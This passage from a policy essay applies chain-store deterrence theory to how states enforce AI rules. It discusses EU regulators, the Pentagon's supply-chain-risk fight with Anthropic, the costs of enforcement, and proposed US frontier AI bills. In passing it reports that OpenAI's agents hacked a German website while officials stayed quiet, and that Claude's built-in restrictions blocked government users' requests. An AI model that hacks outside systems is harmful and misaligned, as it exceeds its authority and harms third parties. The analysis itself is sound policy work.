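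Ireland's regulator got more from two larger companies. In June 2024, after intensive talks, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator asked an Irish court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta's pause evidently hadn't been enough to make X comply without a lawsuit.

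These actions changed the behaviour of the companies they targeted. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also credits the wave of investigations with pushing OpenAI and other large developers to open European offices and publish privacy policies for Europe. This is the best evidence that developers responded to actions against other companies, though most of them faced legal duties and investigations of their own. Opening an office in Ireland looked like compliance, but it later freed OpenAI from the Italian fine.

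Few developers could doubt that the Garante was willing to fight, but they had much better reason to doubt that its penalties would hurt them or survive in court. Its problem was therefore closer to a lack of capability than a lack of reputation.

### The US Defense Department against Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could inflict a much larger loss. It had used Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, since 2024. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) traces the dispute to the department's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

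Here the developer wanted more restrictions on AI than the state did. Anthropic "entered" by refusing to drop the limits from its contract. The state still faced the chain store's problem, because conceding to one supplier could have encouraged others to demand their own limits.

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic before acting against it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) quoted a senior official as saying "We're dead serious" about cutting Anthropic off and making the Pentagon's vendors do the same. Claude was then the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon stood to lose something by carrying out the threat.

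The government carried out its threat within weeks. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these measures and calls the government's written justification for them "slim".

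Anthropic's lawyer argued on appeal that the department could have just stopped buying Claude. He also said the government usually keeps the supply-risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Ending the contract would have solved the department's immediate problem with Claude. The wider ban added a large penalty, as one would expect from a defender trying to deter other challengers, though anger or a real fear about security could also explain it.

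The courts disagreed about the motive. Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because the government had used two laws to impose the label, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one of the lawsuits, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly and had not acted on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A senior Pentagon official replied that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

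In September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Restrictions Anthropic built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

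How other developers can avoid the same treatment depends on the government's motive. A company could keep its objections private if the government was punishing criticism, but even a silent company would have to give up its limits if the government was enforcing its right to unrestricted use. Both rulings could be correct, since they concern different government decisions, but they leave other developers unsure which conduct the state will fight.

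The penalty may also have spread further than the order. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Such uncertainty raises P for any developer whose customers sell to the government.

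Other companies appeared to fall into line. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that all eight companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. The Next Web took this as a message that the Pentagon would replace any company that set limits on military use.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the deals to the punishment of Anthropic. By February, before the designation, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Some of the eight companies already had contracts when the department announced the deals. Anthropic's removal also created an opening in a valuable market, so even a company that did not fear punishment had a reason to sign. The clearest sign of deterrence would be a company that insisted on similar limits before March and gave them up because of what happened to Anthropic.

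Some of the audience sided with Anthropic. In April, a group of trade associations filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court (Industry Trade Associations 2026). Joining a brief is an easy way to object, and a company can do so through its trade association while accepting the Pentagon's terms. Still, the brief suggests that the fight persuaded other companies that the government was dangerous to deal with, which may hurt the government when it next needs a supplier.

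After losing the appeal, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By holding out, Anthropic may be earning a reputation of its own. The state can end that contest by winning in court, but if it settled and restored the limits, every other supplier would see that holding out works.

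## What the reputation would cost, and cheaper ways to be believed

When the Pentagon banned Claude, it gave up the only AI model then available on its classified systems. By May it had agreements with eight other companies, so it may have gone without a comparable model for only a few months. Fighting a developer can also cause longer-lasting losses, many of them to people who have no say in the decision. All of these losses count toward x, the state's loss from one fight.

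### What a fight costs

The state's own spending is probably the smallest item. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the US government (Your AI Reference, 2026).

A fight that keeps an AI off the market could cost hundreds of times CAISI's proposed yearly budget. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If that valuation is correct and investors discount the company's profits at 5 percent a year, a fight that delayed all those profits by a year would destroy about $60 billion. Rivals would pick up some of the lost business, so the country would lose less than the company's owners, but customers would lose something too. Few fights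 would cause such a long and broad delay. A short delay to one product might cost a hundredth as much, which is still six times CAISI's proposed yearly budget.

Fights can also scare off investment, even before the first one happens. Technology shares fell sharply after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, because investors feared a slower data centre build-out, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* The fall shows that expected policy moves share prices, but it doesn't show that money left the country, and Anthropic's record flotation came within weeks. Staff could also emigrate, though OpenAI and other large developers responded to Europe's investigations by opening offices there.

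A developer that expects punishment has a reason to hide its work, and companies already hide things when penalties are mild. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and that company officials kept quiet for weeks after they found out. Concealment weakens the state's threat. If the state fights every violation it finds but finds only half, a developer faces a 50 percent chance of a fight, and the state can't deter anyone whose b is above 0.5, whatever its reputation.

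Losses from retaliation by a foreign state are harder to estimate, because most fights would provoke no retaliation and a few might provoke a great deal. If sabotaging a foreign laboratory carried a 1 percent chance of a conflict with losses of 1,000v, the risk alone would add 10v to x. With δ at 0.9, that is more than a state could justify by deterrence, even if one fight deterred everyone else for good. Reputation can justify fines and bans much more easily than attacks on foreign data centres, which a state should consider only if the project itself is dangerous enough to justify them.

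Some of the projects a state punishes will be harmless. Even judges who have studied the evidence can disagree about how dangerous a system is, as two federal courts did over related decisions about Claude. The threat also deters harmless developers, who never appear in any record. Suppose one in five deterred developers would have released something harmless, and the loss from each of those missing products is v, the same as the gain from stopping a dangerous one. The average gain per deterred developer is then 0.8v − 0.2v = 0.6v, and the highest fighting cost the state can bear falls by 40 percent.

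### The cost of consistency

A state that relies on its reputation often can't decide each case on its merits. In the example from Kreps and Wilson with 20 challengers, accommodating the first would destroy a reputation worth 32, so a normal defender would still fight that challenger even if doing so lowered its payoff by 30 instead of 1.

The first developer to break a licensing rule might be a hospital with a harmless diagnostic model, and shutting it down might harm the public 30 times as much as an ordinary fight. If nobody were watching, the state would ignore the violation. But if ignoring it would convince 19 other developers that the state gives in, the state would shut the model down to deter them. The 1965 memo that justified staying in Vietnam mainly by America's reputation shows how far a government can take this reasoning.

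The damage from a lapse depends on what developers infer from it. If they can all see that the hospital is a special case, they learn little about their own prospects when it is allowed to pass. Unfortunately, most developers can find some reason to consider their own case special too.

A state can reduce this problem by publishing its exemptions before anyone enters. The June draft would have required audits only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It also defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A government that left the hospital alone under such rules would reveal nothing about its willingness to fight a large company.

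Exemptions are most valuable when they cover developers that the state couldn't have deterred. These developers enter with or without an exemption, so by exempting them the state loses nothing extra and avoids fighting them. But the state has to recognise them in advance, and developers it could have deterred would also try to qualify, for example by moving a risky project into a new company with little revenue.

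### How expensive a fight can be

The cost limit in Milgrom and Roberts's model depends on v, δ and the undeterrable share q. Nobody has measured these for AI developers, so the values used here are assumptions. If δ is 0.9, the limit per fight is 9v when every developer is deterrable, about 2.1v when a quarter are undeterrable and about 0.8v when half are. A fight that costs 2v is well worthwhile in the first case, barely worthwhile in the second and not worthwhile in the third.

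Suppose that the state faces a series of 20 developers and doesn't discount, that q is 0.25, and that developers believe from the start that the state will fight every entry. Five developers enter and the state fights them all, while the other 15 stay out. The state's total is 15v − 5x, so it breaks even when x is 3v. The table changes one assumption at a time, and v always means the original gain from one deterred developer.

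| Changed assumption | Fights | Developers deterred | Break-even cost of a fight | State's total if a fight costs 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 3v | 5v |
| 40 developers instead of 20 | 10 | 30 | 3v | 10v |
| A tenth are undeterrable | 2 | 18 | 9v | 14v |
| Half are undeterrable | 10 | 10 | v | −10v |
| Deterring each developer is worth half as much | 5 | 15 | 1.5v | −2.5v |
| One in five deterred developers is harmless | 5 | 15 | 1.8v | −v |

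The break-even cost depends most on the undeterrable share. Doubling that share from a quarter to a half cuts the break-even cost by two thirds, because the state fights more often and deters fewer developers. Halving v only halves the break-even cost, and doubling the length of the series doesn't change it. The undeterrable share is also hard to estimate in advance, since the state may not learn that a developer is undeterrable until the developer enters.

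The example favors the state by assuming that developers believe it immediately. Suppose they initially think there is a 1 percent chance that it is tough, and b is 0.5 for every developer who can be deterred. At worst, six of the deterrable developers would test the state before the rest gave up. It would then fight 11 times and deter only nine developers, so the break-even cost would be about 0.8v. Six tests matter much less in a series of 200, where they would lower the break-even cost from 3v to 2.6v. A state that faces only a few developers would therefore gain a lot if they believed its threat before the first fight.

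### Ways to be believed without a record of fights

Milgrom and Roberts were answering economists who thought that a firm had "cheaper or more certain means" of protecting a monopoly than predation. They showed that fighting can be rational, but not that it is the cheapest option. A chain store may have few good alternatives because, unlike a state, it can't pass a law against opening shops.

A statute that fixes the penalty takes the decision away from officials who would rather accommodate. An official who ignores a clear legal duty risks a lawsuit or a lost job, much as the contract in Rasmusen's market made the incumbent pay an outsider whenever it accommodated. The threat is then credible even against the last developer in the series. A published statute is also harder to misread than a private plan, and a commitment that challengers may misread can be useless.

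Developers still have to believe that the penalty will reach them. Suppose they see a 90 percent chance that the law stays in force, an 80 percent chance that the government detects a violation, a 90 percent chance that it prosecutes and an 80 percent chance that the penalty survives in court. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that they pay is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52.

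That is just enough to deter a developer whose b is 0.5, but far too little for one whose b is 0.9. To rely on a statute, a government may need to raise several of these chances or lower b.

An independent agency with a narrow mandate could make prosecution more likely. Ministers worry about investment, elections and the AI their own departments want to use. An agency responsible only for compliance loses less by prosecuting, so it is closer to the tough type. Italy's Garante fits this description, but its fine against OpenAI failed over jurisdiction, a problem that independence doesn't solve.

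The June draft instead placed CAISI inside the Department of Commerce, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the draft's two main sponsors. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, whose department also promotes American business, so a developer could reasonably hope that someone would overrule CAISI.

Building assessment capacity in advance makes detection more likely and fights less expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a requirement to assess models before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI could properly assess only three releases in five, a developer would have a good chance of releasing a dangerous model without a proper assessment. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry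 of private assessors. If CAISI spent all of the $100 million in the June draft on these laboratories, it would have $20 million for each, which is small compared with the cost of even a short delay to one important product.

The last method is to make penalties harsher, which lowers b. The June draft allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a release worth $900 million involved one continuing violation, the maximum fine would take 900 days to match the gain, and b would take 1,800 days, or nearly five years, to fall to 0.5.

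The same fine would hurt some companies much more than others. Over a year it comes to $365 million, which is almost three quarters of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, but less than 0.03 percent of Anthropic's valuation when it went public. A penalty set as a share of revenue would be more even. Courts may also be more reluctant to uphold very harsh penalties, and a mistaken one does more damage.

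Blocking a release relies less on deterrence. The developer loses the gain it hoped to make from the product, and the public is safe from the model even if the developer is willing to try again. This only works before anyone has published the weights.

### Which powers in the US bills bind the government

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens if officials avoid a fight by doing nothing.

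| Provision | Bill | Result if federal officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block a dangerous model | FRONTIER, SAFE | The developer can release it |
| Approval required before release | MONITOR | The model stays off the market |
| Power to limit how fast capabilities grow | SAFE | No limit applies |
| Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | SAFE | Injured parties can still sue |
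| No override of stronger state laws | All three | States can still enforce their own laws |

Many of the strongest powers are discretionary. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, but neither would have to do so. Earlier proposals also left the decision to officials. The original FRONTIER Act let the Secretary suspend development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Another bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, provided that the Department of Homeland Security "may order" a shutdown. Developers have to guess whether officials will use such a power, so the government is back in the position of Selten's chain store.

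The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could no longer accommodate the developer just by doing nothing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A government under pressure could still approve everything, but someone would have to sign each approval. The government would also still have to punish a developer that released a model without asking.

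Liability depends least on the government's resolve. If a runaway model damages a company's systems, the company will want compensation, so its threat to sue is credible even if it never expects to sue anyone again. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms would give a developer's other obligations consequences. But it points out that the framework it examined contains only one principle on liability, which someone still has to turn into a workable standard. Liability also comes after the harm, and a developer can't pay damages that exceed what it is worth.

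State laws mean that a developer faces more than one defender. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Suppose a developer sees a 40 percent chance that the federal government will fight and a 30 percent chance that each of the three states will. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one fights is 79 percent. But the state laws mainly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer that meets those requirements may still be able to release a dangerous model.

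The SAFE AI Act would also leave an 18-month gap before most of its measures start, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. Hashim and colleagues had reported in November that, by some estimates, AI could be training more powerful successors on its own by the following summer. During the gap, the government would depend on developers believing that it would use its emergency powers. A known starting date also gives developers a reason to finish risky projects before the rules take effect.

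### Wrong punishments and repealed laws

A rule that officials can't bend will sometimes punish the wrong project. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing" a perfect set of rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both use such verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Verifiers may adapt faster than Congress can, but if developers choose and pay them, the most lenient ones could attract the most business.

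The best reply is to fix in law the consequence of failing a safety test, but let the test itself change. For example, Congress could require the government to block any model that fails and leave CAISI to update the test. The SAFE AI Act would go part of the way by requiring models to meet standards that the government sets. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises both due process and a law that adapts as the technology changes.

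A high threshold would also prevent many mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. But developers could safely ignore the government's threats in any case below the threshold. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

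A rigid rule may be worth some mistaken punishments if it makes developers believe the state sooner. In the example with 20 developers, suppose the state loses 2v in each fight and the rule persuades all six developers who would have tested it to stay out. The state saves 12v by avoiding six fights and gains 6v from deterring those developers, for a total of 18v. Two additional fights against harmless projects would lose it 4v. The rule is much less worthwhile for a state that developers already believe, because it leads to the same mistakes with little extra deterrence.

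The other objection is that a later Congress can repeal what this one enacts. The politics of AI have already reversed twice since 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once called for licensing powerful models, and that the federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate such models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift back towards concern after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

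Rules can also become weaker before they pass. After the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, several state legislatures emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Industry money also adds pressure. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation started with more than $100 million, but received no new donations in the last full quarter before the midterms.

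Repealing a statute is at least slow and public, because it takes votes in both houses, whereas a president can ruin a reputation for fighting in an afternoon by letting one developer off. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same slowness would protect a law once Congress had passed it.

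A government that wants to avoid a fight can write weak standards, leave posts unfilled or take years over an investigation, all of which are quieter than repeal. A year after California passed its frontier AI law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats the state's choices in implementing it as important for AI governance well beyond California. Congress can also waive a penalty for a case it cares about, as it did when it let aid to Pakistan resume in 1981. A developer that the military depends on might expect the same treatment.
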